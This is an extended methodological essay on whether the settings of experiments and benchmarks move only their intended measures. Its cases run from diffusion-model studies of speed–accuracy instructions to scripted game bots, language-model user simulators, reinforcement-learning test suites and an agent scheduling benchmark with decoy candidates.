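| Setting | Correct answers | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| v = 1, a = 1.2, t₀ = 0.4 s | 77% | 0.72 s |
| Drift rate halved to 0.5 | 65% | 0.75 s |
| Boundary separation raised to 1.6 | 83% | 0.93 s |
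| Non-decision time raised to 0.6 s | 77% | 0.92 s |

The last two changes slow people almost equally, but only the wider boundaries make them more accurate. Researchers usually fit the model to the full distribution of response times for right and wrong answers. The columns of a response matrix in this field are therefore estimates that depend on a model, unlike a column such as tool-choice accuracy, which is a simple count.

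### Four manipulations and what they moved

In *Interpreting the parameters of the diffusion model* (2004), Voss, Rothermund and Voss tested all four parameters with the orange and blue squares. In their first experiment, 36 students at the University of Trier each did 40 trials in each of four conditions. The standard squares had 53% of their pixels in the majority colour, and the difficult ones had 51.5%. In the accuracy condition, the students were told to work especially carefully and had 3 seconds to answer instead of 1.5. In the response-handicap condition, they had to use the same finger for both answer keys, starting from a key in between.

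A second experiment, with 24 students, was meant to shift the starting point. Correct answers of one colour earned 10 points and wrong ones lost 5, while correct answers of the other colour earned 5 and wrong ones lost 10. The more valuable colour was orange for half the students and blue for the other half.

In the matrix below, bold marks the target of each manipulation and a dagger marks a statistically significant change. The first three rows of changes are relative to the standard condition. The last row compares the students rewarded for orange with those rewarded for blue, and its drift rates are averaged over two levels of difficulty.

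| | Boundary separation | Starting point, z/a | Drift rate, orange squares | Drift rate, blue squares | Non-decision time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard condition | 1.18 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 0.47 |
| Difficult squares | +0.01 | −0.02 | **−0.43†** | **−0.46†** | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | **+0.19†** | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.15 | +0.05† |
| Response handicap | −0.02 | +0.07† | +0.13 | +0.38† | **+0.26†** |
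| Orange worth more | −0.06 | **+0.10†** | +0.22 | −0.27 | −0.05 |

Every target parameter moved in the predicted direction, which is strong evidence of what Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. Some manipulations also moved parameters they were not meant to move. Asking for accuracy lengthened non-decision time by 50 milliseconds, and Voss and colleagues thought it plausible that people move more slowly when they are under less time pressure. The one-finger rule shifted the starting point and raised the drift rate for blue squares. Voss and colleagues nevertheless write in their closing discussion that this handicap had no effect on the decision-related parameters, which contradicts their own results. Both of its unintended effects are weak, and a correction for the number of comparisons would remove them but keep the effect of asking for accuracy on non-decision time.

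The reward row looks perfectly selective if we count only the daggers, and Voss and colleagues concluded that the rewards affected no other parameter. But the drift rates differed by 0.22 and 0.27, about half the effect of deliberately making the squares harder, and both differences favoured the better-paid colour. The difference in non-decision time was as large as the one marked significant in the accuracy row. The second experiment compared two small, separate groups of people, so an equivalence test might well have classed these cells as "undetermined".

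### Does asking for speed lower the quality of evidence?

An unintended effect of speed instructions on non-decision time is easy to accept, since people in a hurry may press buttons faster. *“Reliable organisms from unreliable components” revisited* lets non-decision time differ between speed and accuracy conditions from the outset, because this substantially improves the standard model's fit. An effect on drift rate is more troubling, because drift rate is supposed to reflect the quality of the evidence, and it isn't obvious why an instruction to hurry would make a stimulus less informative.

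*The Hare and the Tortoise* (Rae, Heathcote and colleagues, 2014) nevertheless reports such a leak. When people judged brightness, stressing speed lowered both the amount of evidence they required and the quality of the evidence they gathered. Two different decision models gave this result, as did a test that used no model. The two models also gave it for data on recognising words seen earlier and on telling words from non-words.

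Smith and Lilburn's analysis of another data set gives a rough idea of how much the instructions can change drift rate. The data came from an experiment reported by Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018) in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, in which 20 students judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Smith and Lilburn fitted a version of the diffusion model that let drift rate differ between the two instructions. They used a smaller noise constant, so the values are not comparable with those above.

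| | Accuracy stressed | Speed stressed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary separation (target) | 0.156 | 0.085 | −46% |
| Drift rate, hard stimuli | 0.174 | 0.153 | −12% |
| Drift rate, easy stimuli | 0.316 | 0.272 | −14% |

The instruction mainly changed caution, but it also lowered drift rate by an eighth, which could mislead anyone comparing people's abilities. The extra parameters were not clearly justified for every student. Smith and Lilburn compared the models using AIC and BIC, two scores that reward a close fit and penalise additional parameters. The model that let the instruction affect drift rate beat the one that didn't for 11 of the 20 students on AIC, but for only 8 on BIC, which penalises additional parameters more heavily.

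Other experiments disagree about the direction of the effect. *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* reports a drift rate of 0.08 when speed was stressed and 0.05 when accuracy was stressed, so people appeared to have better evidence when hurried. In *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks*, instructions changed boundary separation and non-decision time but not drift rate. The Bayes factor for a change in drift rate was 0.07, which is evidence against a change, since the data were about 14 times more probable without one.

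*Reexamining the Effects of Speed-Accuracy Instructions with a Diffusion-Model-Based Analysis* (2023) presents the main counter-argument to Rae and colleagues and covers four large experiments with over a million responses. With every parameter free to vary, the instructions affected boundary separation most, non-decision time next, and drift rate only slightly. Average drift rate and its trial-to-trial variability changed together, and their effects on accuracy and response time cancelled out. When the analysis held this variability constant across instructions, the difference in drift rate disappeared.

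The cancellation can occur because several combinations of parameters can describe similar behaviour. Suppose drift rate varies between trials around an average v with standard deviation η. On some trials it points towards the wrong answer, and deliberating longer does not help. As the boundaries move further apart, accuracy approaches Φ(v/η), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An average of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.15 gives the same limit, 97.7%, as an average of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A higher average drift rate therefore does not necessarily mean that people have become better at the task.

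The 2023 analysis did not rule out a real effect of speed instructions on drift rate. Under extreme time pressure, drift rate fell along with the other two parameters, perhaps because people cut short the time they spend taking in the stimulus. Speed instructions may therefore leave drift rate unchanged under moderate pressure and lower it only when the pressure is extreme. That would explain some of the disagreement between experiments, since "be fast" can mean very different things in different laboratories.

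### Seventeen teams working blind

Researchers who know which parameter a manipulation should move can unintentionally choose the analysis that confirms their expectation. Dutilh and colleagues therefore invited experts to work out from the data alone what had changed between two conditions. They built 14 data sets from the moving-dots experiment, each with two conditions that differed in difficulty, speed instructions, bias, some combination of these, or nothing. To create bias, they made one direction of movement twice as common as the other and told the participants. No manipulation was meant to affect non-decision time.

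The seventeen participating teams knew that the data were real, that the task involved moving dots and that the order of trials was shuffled, but not which manipulations distinguished the conditions. Dutilh and colleagues also shuffled the data sets and the participant numbers, swapped the two conditions in half the sets, and relabelled some left and right responses. For each set, a team had to say whether each of ease, caution, bias and non-decision time was higher in one condition, higher in the other or the same in both, for a total of 56 verdicts per team.

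No two teams used the same procedure. Ten used versions of the diffusion model, and two relied on summary statistics and experience. The other five used the linear ballistic accumulator (LBA), a related model in which evidence for each answer accumulates separately at a steady rate, without moment-to-moment noise. Two of the LBA teams differed on only one verdict. Agreement between kinds of method was lowest between LBA teams and teams using the simplest diffusion model, averaging 62% per pair of teams.

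On average, the teams were right 71% of the time, and the best team reached 84%. These figures are less impressive given that a team could have scored 52% by always answering "no difference", which was the correct answer in 29 of the 56 cases. The two teams without a formal model averaged 74%, as good as the diffusion teams.

When speed instructions differed between the conditions, diffusion teams tended to report a mistaken change in non-decision time as well as the change in caution, while LBA teams tended to report a mistaken change in ease. Both groups analyzed the same responses from the same participants, so the choice of model determined which unintended parameter appeared to change. With conclusions about non-decision time excluded, the best diffusion team was right 93% of the time, although Dutilh and colleagues made this calculation only after seeing the results.

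All these scores also depend on an answer key that assumes the instructions affected only caution. Some teams raised this issue before submitting their verdicts, and Dutilh and colleagues later tried two other keys. If speed instructions also shorten non-decision time, the score for teams using the simplest diffusion model rises from 74% to 83%, and the score for LBA teams falls from 66% to 56%. If the instructions instead lower ease, the two groups score almost the same, 78% and 76%, on the 11 data sets that can be rescored. Blinding prevented the teams from steering towards an expected answer, but it couldn't show what the instructions actually changed.

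### Three readings of a leak

In *Speed–accuracy manipulations and diffusion modeling*, Lerche and Voss ask whether speed–accuracy manipulations really change non-decision time or whether the apparent change comes from how the parameters are estimated. Smith and Lilburn raise a third possibility, that the theory behind the parameters is wrong. An AI evaluator who finds that decoys lower a reasoning score has the same three explanations to consider.

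If the manipulation is at fault, the estimates are correct and the instruction really changes several things. People told to be accurate may try harder, and they may check that their finger is on the right button before pressing it. Dutilh and colleagues cite brain recordings by Rinkenauer and colleagues as evidence that speed instructions affect non-decision time as well as caution. *Not all Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Manipulations Have the Same Psychological Effect* (Katsimpokis, Hawkins and van Maanen, 2020) reports three experiments in which verbal cues and response deadlines affected different components of the diffusion model. Voss and colleagues changed both the wording and the deadline in their accuracy condition, so either could have caused the leak.

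A manipulation can also fail by doing nothing. In the moving-dots experiment, making one direction more common biased people's answers when speed was stressed but had no systematic effect when accuracy was stressed. So most teams found no bias in three data sets where the answer key included one. The scoring counted these as misses, although the data probably contained no bias.

If the estimates are at fault, the instruction may have changed only caution, and the fitting procedure has spread the effect over several parameters. The recognition-memory experiment offers some support for this reading, because estimates from one fitting program showed that the instructions changed non-decision time, while those from EZ, a simplified method, showed no such change. The best score in the blinded study also came from using EZ, which produced fewer false reports about non-decision time. But agreement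 with the answer key doesn't prove that EZ is more accurate, because a method that is poor at detecting changes in non-decision time would also do well on a key that contains none.

Smith and Lilburn blame the standard model's assumption, at least for moving dots, that evidence starts arriving abruptly and then keeps a constant average quality. This may be nearly true for a spot of light, since the visual system finishes combining the signal within about 100 milliseconds. For moving dots, an earlier experiment by Watamaniuk and Sekuler suggests that this takes around 450 milliseconds, because the direction emerges only from many small movements. If the evidence improves gradually, a hurried person decides while it is still poor. Fitting a constant-drift model would then give a lower drift rate under speed instructions, even if the person had changed only their caution.

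Smith and Lilburn therefore let the drift and the noise grow over time, and this model fitted the data better overall than the standard one. Unlike the blinded teams, they had the advantage of knowing the manipulations. Their explanation is also most convincing for moving dots, but Rae and colleagues found the leak in three other tasks. Smith and Lilburn suggest that evidence may build up gradually in some of those tasks too.

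*Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* provides further evidence against the standard theory. Most earlier studies compared two levels of time pressure, but this one used five, with 20 people doing 5,000 trials each. Several features of the response times, including the difference in response time between wrong and right answers, followed a U-shape as the pressure changed. A diffusion model in which time pressure affects only boundary separation cannot reproduce these curves, and an experiment with two levels could not have revealed them.

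Researchers cannot tell these readings apart from a single matrix, because each can produce the same number in the same off-target cell. They have to vary one factor and keep the others fixed. Katsimpokis and colleagues varied the manipulation by comparing cues with deadlines. The blinded teams varied the model and the fitting method. But they all worked from the same speed instructions, so even if every team had reached the same conclusion, they could not have shown that those instructions changed only caution.

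## Scripted game players whose settings had to pass an admission test

Researchers can write a setting into a computer program's code and see where it acts, whereas psychologists cannot look inside a person to check that an instruction to hurry changed only their caution. *Beyond Asking* tests how well a language model can infer a player's habits from a written record of a game. Lu, Yuan and Wang needed players whose habits they already knew, so they wrote bots, or scripted players, with four traits that each run from 0 to 1.

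These knobs are traits of the players, and turning one up does not make the task harder. The case is useful because Lu and colleagues specified every part of a selectivity test in advance, including which metric each knob should move, in which direction, and how much drift they would tolerate in the others.

### Four traits and where they act

The bots play a shooting game in which enemies enter from the top of the screen and fire at the player's ship. Destroyed enemies drop orbs, which vanish if the player doesn't collect them. The player has two limited abilities: a burst of missiles that clears the screen and a short period of invulnerability. One part of each bot's program decides whether to chase something, another steers the ship, and a third uses the abilities.

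| Trait | What the setting changes | Metric it should move |
|---|---|---|
| Dodge | Reaction interval, from 420 milliseconds at 0 to 80 at 1, as well as how far the bot looks and how precisely it moves | Hits taken per minute of exposure (down) |
| Collector | How much of the time the bot is willing to chase orbs | Share of orbs collected (up) |
| Aggression | How much of the time the bot is willing to chase enemies, and how closely it presses up beneath them | Average distance from the top of the screen (down) |
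| Skill | Probability of using an ability when an opportunity arises | Attempts to use an ability per minute of exposure (up) |

Every two seconds, the program draws one random number between 0 and 1 for Collector and another for Aggression. The bot may chase orbs while the first number is below its Collector value, so a bot set to 0.6 can chase them about 60% of the time. Aggression works the same way for enemies. Lu and colleagues preferred this to letting a bot lock on to one target, because locking on loosened the link between the setting and the behaviour.

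Naming a setting in the code doesn't guarantee that it produces an observable trait. *Can we infer player behavior tendencies from a player's decision-making data?* (Shergadwala, Teng and Seif El-Nasr, 2021) models players of a mining game called BoomTown and treats the weights in their decision formula as their true traits, without checking that the weights produce observable traits. When a player chooses a direction, the formula divides the weight on the amount of gold by the weight on its distance. Doubling both weights leaves every choice of direction unchanged, so nobody could distinguish a player with the original weights from one with the doubled weights using these choices alone.

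### The three conditions

To test a trait for admission to their benchmark, Lu and colleagues set it to six levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They ran each level with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs per trait.

The first condition is a monotone response. Spearman's ρ between the trait's level and its metric must be at least 0.6 in the expected direction, with no significant stretch in which the metric moves the wrong way. The metric must also be *held out*, meaning that it isn't used to define the trait. Otherwise a trait could pass by definition. If Dodge sets the reaction interval and is also measured by it, a perfect correlation confirms only that the program applies the setting.

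Hits per minute is a good held-out metric for Dodge because nothing in the code sets the number of hits. The metric for Aggression, the bot's vertical position, is weaker because the setting controls how closely the bot moves up beneath enemies. Skill has a similar problem, since its metric is roughly the setting multiplied by the number of opportunities per minute.

The isolation condition checks whether each trait also affects metrics other than its own. Lu and colleagues correlate each trait's level with all four metrics, producing a response matrix of 16 correlations. Each trait's correlation with its own metric must dominate, and any other correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 counts as cross-talk.

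The difference between levels must also exceed the variation between random seeds. Lu and colleagues pair each run at one level with each run at the neighbouring level, which gives 25 pairs. They merge the two levels if the higher level's run is further in the expected direction in fewer than 70% of the pairs. They also compare the top level with 0.4 and 0.6. The 70% threshold is lenient, since two levels with no real difference would pass about 15% of the time. The test mostly determines how finely an evaluator can set the trait, because levels that fail are merged and no minimum number of remaining levels is stated.

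All four traits passed. Aggression had the strongest single-metric effect, with a ρ of about −0.91. Lu and colleagues report that some traits had markedly more distinguishable levels than others, but they don't publish the number for each trait or the 12 off-target correlations.

They fixed the metrics and thresholds before any language model had responded to a record, so they could not have chosen thresholds that favored a model. They could still have adjusted the bots after watching them play, and evidently did some of this, since they had tried and abandoned the version that locked on to targets. Such adjustments are normal during development, but they make a pass less impressive unless the final runs used new seeds.

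### What 30 runs can rule out

Isolation is a claim that 12 correlations are small, so its strength depends on how precisely 30 runs can measure a correlation. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation r measured on n runs,

tanh( artanh(r) ± z√((1 + 0.5r²)/(n − 3)) ),

where z is 1.645 for a 90% interval. If an off-target correlation came out at exactly zero in 30 runs, the interval would run from −0.31 to +0.31.

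With 30 runs, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 would therefore pass only if the observed correlation were about 0.22 or less. With a margin of 0.3, even an observed correlation of zero would fail. An evaluator would need about 93 runs to have an 80% chance of passing at that margin when the true correlation is zero.

The actual rule is looser than an equivalence test because it compares only the estimate with 0.5 and ignores the interval. An observed correlation of 0.45 would pass, although its interval of 0.15 to 0.67 is good evidence of a leak. Even a true correlation of 0.6, which is strong enough to admit a trait on its own metric, would pass about one time in four.

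A correlation of 0.5 can also correspond to a large change in play. Lu and colleagues' mid-level reference bots took about five hits per minute, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. If runs in the admission test varied as much, a trait that steadily added 2.5 hits per minute between its lowest and highest levels would have a correlation of about 0.5 with the hit rate. A trait could therefore count as isolated under this test and still make a bot take about 50% more hits.

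### How collecting could affect dodging

Collector and Aggression are the traits most likely to affect Dodge's metric. Lu and colleagues designed the program so that traits would not share a channel, because nobody could distinguish two traits that shared one by looking at behaviour. But Collector and Aggression share the module that decides whether to chase something, although each has its own random draw.

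When the bot chases an orb or an enemy, it moves towards that object *instead of* in the safest direction. Both traits also reduce the safety margin that the bot requires before it sets off,

T_safe = T₀(1 − 0.5θ),

where θ is the trait's value and T₀ is the margin at zero. A bot with Collector at 1 needs only half the margin of a bot at 0. It therefore spends less time dodging and takes bigger risks, even though its reactions are just as fast. An aggressive bot also flies closer to the enemies. Both traits could easily raise the number of hits, and a pass on the isolation condition does not rule this out.

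Other results suggest that the traits do interfere with one another. Lu and colleagues tested a simple rule that estimates each trait by rescaling one statistic, such as vertical position for Aggression. Rescaling does not change the ranking of players, so the rule's score is the correlation between the statistic and the true trait. On 90 sessions in which all four traits varied, that correlation was 0.45 for Aggression, far below the 0.91 that the appendix on admission reports for the same kind of metric.

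Squaring these figures suggests that Aggression explains roughly 83% of the variation in vertical position in one case and 20% in the other. If random seeds added the same amount of noise in both, the other traits must have caused most of the remaining variation, though the two sets of runs may also have differed in other ways. However, a regression on 17 behavioural statistics recovered Aggression at 0.83 from the same 90 sessions, so the records did contain information about Aggression. Vertical position alone was a poor guide to it, as one would expect if the other traits also affect where a bot flies.

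The traits could interact this way even if each had passed its own sweep, so an evaluator would need to repeat each sweep with the other traits set to low and high values.

### Simulated people with no separate channels

An evaluator can at least find such a path in a scripted bot by reading the code. When researchers instead simulate people by describing them to a language model, there are no separate channels to inspect.

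In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two simulators in which a language model plays a user browsing recommended films or CDs. An activity trait is meant to determine only how long the user keeps browsing. These are the results for films with Agent4Rec, one of the simulators.

| Trait raised from low to high | Pages viewed | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
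| Activity | 1.00 to 3.10 | 3.18 to 7.44 |
| Conformity | 1.36 to 1.32 | 3.74 to 3.86 |
| Diversity | 1.10 to 1.08 | 3.34 to 3.50 |

Raising activity more than doubled satisfaction, although the later pages contained worse recommendations. Very active simulated users also chose films that matched their stated tastes less closely. But among the real people whose film ratings the simulation was based on, more active users gave lower ratings on average.

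In the other simulator, SimUSER, the number of pages rose only from 4.44 to 4.97, but satisfaction rose from 4.85 to 7.12. The list of recommendations had only five pages, which left the page count, the target metric, almost no room to rise but did not limit the leak into satisfaction.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, wrote a better isolation rule than a cut-off on correlations. They describe a user to a language model, reverse one trait, such as appetite for risk, and measure the change in an unrelated choice, such as the colour of a phone case. A test case counts as sensitive if the probability of choosing an option shifts by more than 15 percentage points. A description passes if at most 5% of test cases are sensitive, the reversed trait keeps at least 90% of its usual effect on the choices it is supposed to influence, and the model follows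 any colour preference the description states. For the main set of 477 test cases, they calculated the models' choice probabilities exactly, so the comparison has no sampling noise.

None of the five models passed when the description said the user had no preference about the unrelated attribute. Between 37.7% and 76.3% of cases were sensitive to that attribute, depending on the model, compared with at most 3.6% when the description stated a definite preference. But stating a preference sometimes weakened the target effect too, and one model kept only 82% of its response to the reversed trait. Without the 90% requirement, that description would have counted as selective even though it had partly disabled the knob.

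### Players who behave alike but differ in a trait

The admission test asks whether changing a trait changes behaviour. Lu and colleagues also asked the reverse question, whether two players who behave alike must have similar traits. They ran 300 sessions with random values for all four traits, found each session's nearest neighbour in behaviour, and calculated

r = average trait difference between behavioural twins / average trait difference between random pairs.

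A ratio near 1 means behaviour provides no information about the trait, because players who act alike differ in it as much as randomly paired players do. With only 300 sessions, the ratio would be about 0.2 even if behaviour revealed all four traits perfectly, because even the closest match among 300 players has somewhat different traits.

Skill had the lowest ratio, 0.51, and Collector the highest, 0.82. If the trait values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two random players would differ by 0.33 on average, and behavioural twins would differ by about 0.17 in Skill and 0.27 in Collector. So a player's behaviour revealed little about Collector when the other traits also varied, even though Collector had passed the admission test. The ratio doesn't show why. Other traits may have masked its effect, or the game may have given players few chances to show it.

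### Nothing to collect

In the standard levels, bots that rarely fight rarely see an orb, so how keen they are to collect orbs barely affects their behavior. GPT-5.6-sol, the stronger of two language models that read the game records, recovered the Collector trait with a correlation of only 0.43. It and every other method did worse on Collector than on Dodge or Skill, except for one clustering method that did slightly better on Collector than on Dodge.

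Lu and colleagues then built a probe level with things to collect. On this level, the language model's correlation rose to 0.92, and every other method they tried there reached at least 0.84. The share of orbs collected, which is calculated without a model, also had a correlation of 0.92.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two figures come from different sets of sessions. The 0.43 comes from 90 sessions in which all four traits varied, and the 0.92 comes from 30 sessions on the probe level. Lu and colleagues do not state whether they held the other traits fixed in those 30. If they did, part of the gain came from removing the other traits' influence. That influence may have been large, judging by the two correlations for Aggression. Running the same bots on both levels would isolate the effect of the orbs.

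A metric can look unresponsive to a knob because the environment never lets the player show the ability being measured. For example, a player who never meets an orb cannot show any interest in collecting one. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise researchers to check that an experiment engages the process they want to study. Their example is that a gambling task with only gains is unsuitable for studying how people respond to gains and losses.

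A lack of opportunities is easy to overlook because, unlike a floor or ceiling effect, it can leave the score far from 0% or 100%. A bot that collects one of the two orbs it meets scores 50%, and dividing by the number of opportunities doesn't make a score based on two orbs reliable. Similarly, in an agent benchmark, a knob that makes error messages vaguer cannot lower a score for recovering from errors if the agent hardly ever meets an error. Evaluators should therefore report the number of opportunities at each level next to the score.

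The record of a session also has to include what each player could have done. Lu and colleagues removed this information from 300 records and had a language model read both versions.

| | Dodge | Collector | Aggression | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Opportunities removed | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The change was meant to make Collector and Skill harder to recover, and it clearly did so for Skill. Lu and colleagues count Collector's fall of 0.04 as a second success, but Aggression, which was not a target, rose by 0.05, so the evidence for Collector is weak. Collector probably changed little because these records contained few orbs, so there was little information about collecting opportunities to remove.

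A lack of opportunity can also hide leakage. On a standard level, a keen collector with nothing to chase keeps dodging, so its hit rate may stay flat even if chasing orbs is dangerous. To look for that leak, the evaluator would sweep the Collector setting on a level with plenty of orbs and count the hits. The leak would matter most in the levels that Lu and colleagues generate for keen collectors, where they deliberately place more of the pickups in the line of fire.

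## Benchmarks whose settings are independent but share one score: MDP Playground and AgentCE-Bench

Lu and colleagues gave each of their bots' settings its own metric. Many benchmarks have several settings but only one score. Their designers may call the settings orthogonal because an evaluator can change one without changing the others. Such knobs are *independent settings*, but their effects on an agent may still be entangled, as with the two knobs in *ToolMATH*.

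### Ten difficulties and one reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Video games confront it with many difficulties at once, so Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *MDP Playground*, generated small artificial environments in which a researcher can add one difficulty at a time. MDP stands for Markov decision process, a standard description of an environment as a set of states, the actions available, and the rules that determine the next state and the reward. The main text lists ten dimensions of difficulty, including these:

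| Dimension | What the setting changes |
|---|---|
| Reward delay | Steps between earning a reward and receiving it |
| Sequence length | Number of states the agent must visit in order to earn a reward |
| Reward density | Share of the possible sequences that earn a reward |
| Noise | Chance of landing in a wrong state, or random error in the reward |
| Time unit | How long each action lasts |
| Action range | How strong an action can be |

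Rajan and colleagues use "orthogonal" to mean that "these dimensions are present independent of each other in environments". A researcher can lengthen the delay and leave the noise at zero. But several settings affect the agent through the same channel.

Delay and sequence length both increase how much an agent has to remember. With a sequence length of n and a delay of d, the agent needs the last n + d observations and actions to choose well. A sequence of three with a delay of one requires as much memory as a sequence of one with a delay of three. The effects of time unit and action range overlap even more. In the simplest version of a task where the agent moves a body towards a target, each step covers a distance proportional to the action multiplied by the time unit. Doubling the time unit and halving the action range leaves the largest possible step unchanged, and Rajan and colleagues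 report an inversely proportional relationship between the two settings in their results.

Sequence length also affects how rare rewards are, even at a fixed reward density. The experiments use eight states, two of which end the episode, and eight actions, each leading to a different state. A sequence cannot repeat a state or include either state that ends the episode, so there are 120 possible sequences of three states and 360 of four. At a density of 0.25, 30 of the three-state sequences and 90 of the four-state sequences are rewarded.

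An agent that moves at random from a non-final state completes a valid sequence of three with a probability of 5/8 × 4/8, or 31%, and so earns a reward about 8% of the time. With sequences of four, it earns one about 3% of the time. If an agent does worse with longer sequences, the cause could be the extra memory it needs or the scarcer feedback.

Rajan and colleagues varied the dimensions, using ten random seeds per level. Rewards fell as the delay grew, and fell more sharply as sequences grew longer. A 2% chance of landing in a random wrong state clearly impaired learning. Reward noise did much less harm, and agents still made progress when its standard deviation was 1, as large as the reward itself.

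These results form a response matrix with many rows and one column. Each row shows that a setting makes learning harder, but there is no second metric to check for unintended effects. For example, noise in the transitions might lower the reward either by preventing an agent from learning or by knocking a well-trained agent off course during evaluation.

To see how much the agents had learned, Rajan and colleagues also tested them in a copy of the environment without noise. Training with noise hurt performance less in this test, and one type of agent, A3C, even seemed to do better after training with some noise in the transitions, perhaps because the random moves made it explore more. Based on the training reward alone, this noise would have seemed only harmful.

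A task can still contain a difficulty when the setting for it is zero. When Rajan and colleagues added reward delays to Atari games, scores fell considerably in Q*bert but often stayed the same in Breakout. They suspect that Breakout already has long delays between an action and its reward, so adding a little more delay makes less difference.

### Seven scores for seven abilities

By contrast, *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduces bsuite, which runs an agent through many small experiments and summarises the results as seven scores, each for one ability, such as memory or exploration.

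In the memory experiment, the agent sees a signal at the first step and has to repeat it N steps later, with N running from 1 to 100. An agent that guesses is right half the time at every N, so a longer wait doesn't make the reward harder to find, which helps isolate memory.

The exploration experiment, Deep Sea, uses an N-by-N grid. The agent starts at the top left and moves down one row per step, going left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, but an agent that always moves right earns a large reward at the end. An agent that moves at random has a 1 in 2^N chance of doing this, or about one in a thousand when N is 10.

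Osband and colleagues compared three agents on both experiments. A2C, whose network can carry information from one step to the next, remembered the signal for up to 30 steps but did badly at Deep Sea. Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for exploration, did well at Deep Sea but couldn't remember the signal for more than one step. This is good evidence that the two scores reflect different abilities, because a single general ability would have put the same agent ahead on both.

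It doesn't show that either knob is selective. A larger Deep Sea grid makes the reward harder to find and also delays it, since the agent receives it only after N moves. An agent might therefore fail on a large grid because it can't work out which early moves led to the reward. This is the credit assignment problem, which bsuite scores separately.

That separate score couldn't reveal the leak, because it comes from other experiments. Enlarging the Deep Sea grid doesn't change an agent's results at balancing a pole, even if it makes credit assignment harder. The evaluator would need to measure exploration and credit assignment within Deep Sea. For instance, they could show the agent the winning route several times and record how long it takes to learn it. The agent would then still have to learn from a late reward, but wouldn't have to find the route itself.

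Some of the scores also share data. The pole-balancing experiment and an experiment about driving an underpowered car up a hill both count towards basic learning, credit assignment and generalisation. An agent that fails either experiment for any reason loses marks on all three scores. Osband and colleagues require experiments to be "targeted" and free of confounding factors. They argue that their experiments meet this requirement because of how they were built, but do not report a test of whether the seven scores are separate. Rajan and colleagues criticise bsuite because its dimensions cannot be controlled individually, but their own environments lack separate scores, which bsuite at least attempts to provide.

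### A schedule with missing entries

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) also call their benchmark's settings orthogonal. *AgentCE-Bench*, first called ACE-Bench, tests agents built on language models. It gives the agent a grid of five rows and seven columns, such as a week of courses with seven time slots a day. Most entries are already filled in, and the agent has to fill the remaining H *hidden slots*, each from its own list of candidates.

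The right choice must satisfy local constraints, which apply to one slot, and global constraints, which apply to the whole grid. In one example, a slot accepts only courses with a difficulty of at most 4 and a price of at most 460, while the whole schedule needs at least 85 credits and may cost at most 10,895. Of the 24 wrong candidates for that slot, 17 break a local constraint, so the agent can discard them without looking at the rest of the schedule. The other seven are decoys, which satisfy the local constraints but make it impossible to satisfy the global ones.

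The agent can search the candidates by attribute and check whether its current choices satisfy the constraints, but each check returns only yes or no. All the data are stored in static files, so runs take few resources and are repeatable.

H is meant to control the horizon, or how long the agent has to keep working. The *decoy budget*, B, is meant to control difficulty independently of H. To make a task, the generator first fills in a correct grid and derives the constraints from it. It then chooses some of the hidden slots to receive decoys and works through them in order. For example, if the correct schedule costs 10,800, a course that costs 100 more than the right one would fit its slot but bring the total to 10,900, just over the limit.

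The generator accepts such a candidate only if it breaks a global constraint for every combination of right answers and decoys in the earlier decoy slots, with right answers in all later slots. This ensures that no mixture of decoys forms a second solution, because every slot after the last decoy in a grid is correct, and the generator has already checked that this decoy makes the grid invalid whatever comes before it.

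When possible, the generator also chooses decoys that violate global constraints only after the agent fills the later slots, so the agent cannot discover its mistake immediately.

However, the method may leave a shortcut. The generator favours decoys that exceed an upper limit, such as the total price. A decoy that breaks the price limit when every other slot is correct must cost more than the right answer, so an agent could avoid all such decoys without planning by always choosing the cheapest candidate that satisfies the local constraints. It would still fall for decoys that exceed other limits, such as total credits, so the shortcut's value depends on the mix of decoy types.

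### Two results and two gaps

Yang and colleagues tested each knob against one metric, using three sizes of the Qwen3.5 language model. With no decoys, the number of interaction steps rose roughly in line with H as H increased from 1 to 21. With H fixed at 15, the score fell as B increased from 0 to 25. In the response matrix, bold marks the intended effects.

| Knob | Steps taken | Score |
|---|---|---|
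| Hidden slots, H | **Rise (with no decoys)** | No separate sweep |
| Decoy budget, B | No result reported | **Falls (with 15 hidden slots)** |

The two missing cells are the off-target ones, so the published sweeps show that each knob has an effect but not whether it affects only its intended metric.

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues ran 13 models on 324 tasks, one for each of 54 combinations of H and B in each of six domains, from meal plans to computer parts. They plotted each model's scores as a heatmap of H against B. They report that the stronger models' scores fall as either setting rises, so H affects the score as well as the number of steps. Very weak models score at the floor for almost every combination of H and B.

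Scores are almost certain to fall as H rises under this scoring rule. The published domain scores are all multiples of 1/54, as they would be if each of a domain's 54 tasks were marked right or wrong. If an agent filled each slot correctly 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete 98% of tasks with one hidden slot but only 74% with 15 and 65% with 21, even though no slot had become harder. The share of hidden slots filled correctly would be a better off-target metric because it would stay at 98%.

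The heatmaps are less useful for finer comparisons. Each cell covers at most six tasks, one per domain, so a single task changes the cell's score by at least 17 points. At a score of 50%, the cell's standard error is about 20 points. Averaging over all levels of B gives 54 tasks per level of H and reduces the standard error to about 7 points, which is small enough to detect a steep decline but too large to show that a change is small. Whether H and B appear to interact in these cells would also depend on whether the evaluator used percentages or log-odds.

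The heatmaps show only scores, so the effect of B on steps is unknown. It is probably not zero, because with more decoys, more candidates survive the local constraints, and a careful agent has to look up their attributes and try more combinations. Yang and colleagues could measure this effect without new runs, since they recorded the number of steps for each model.

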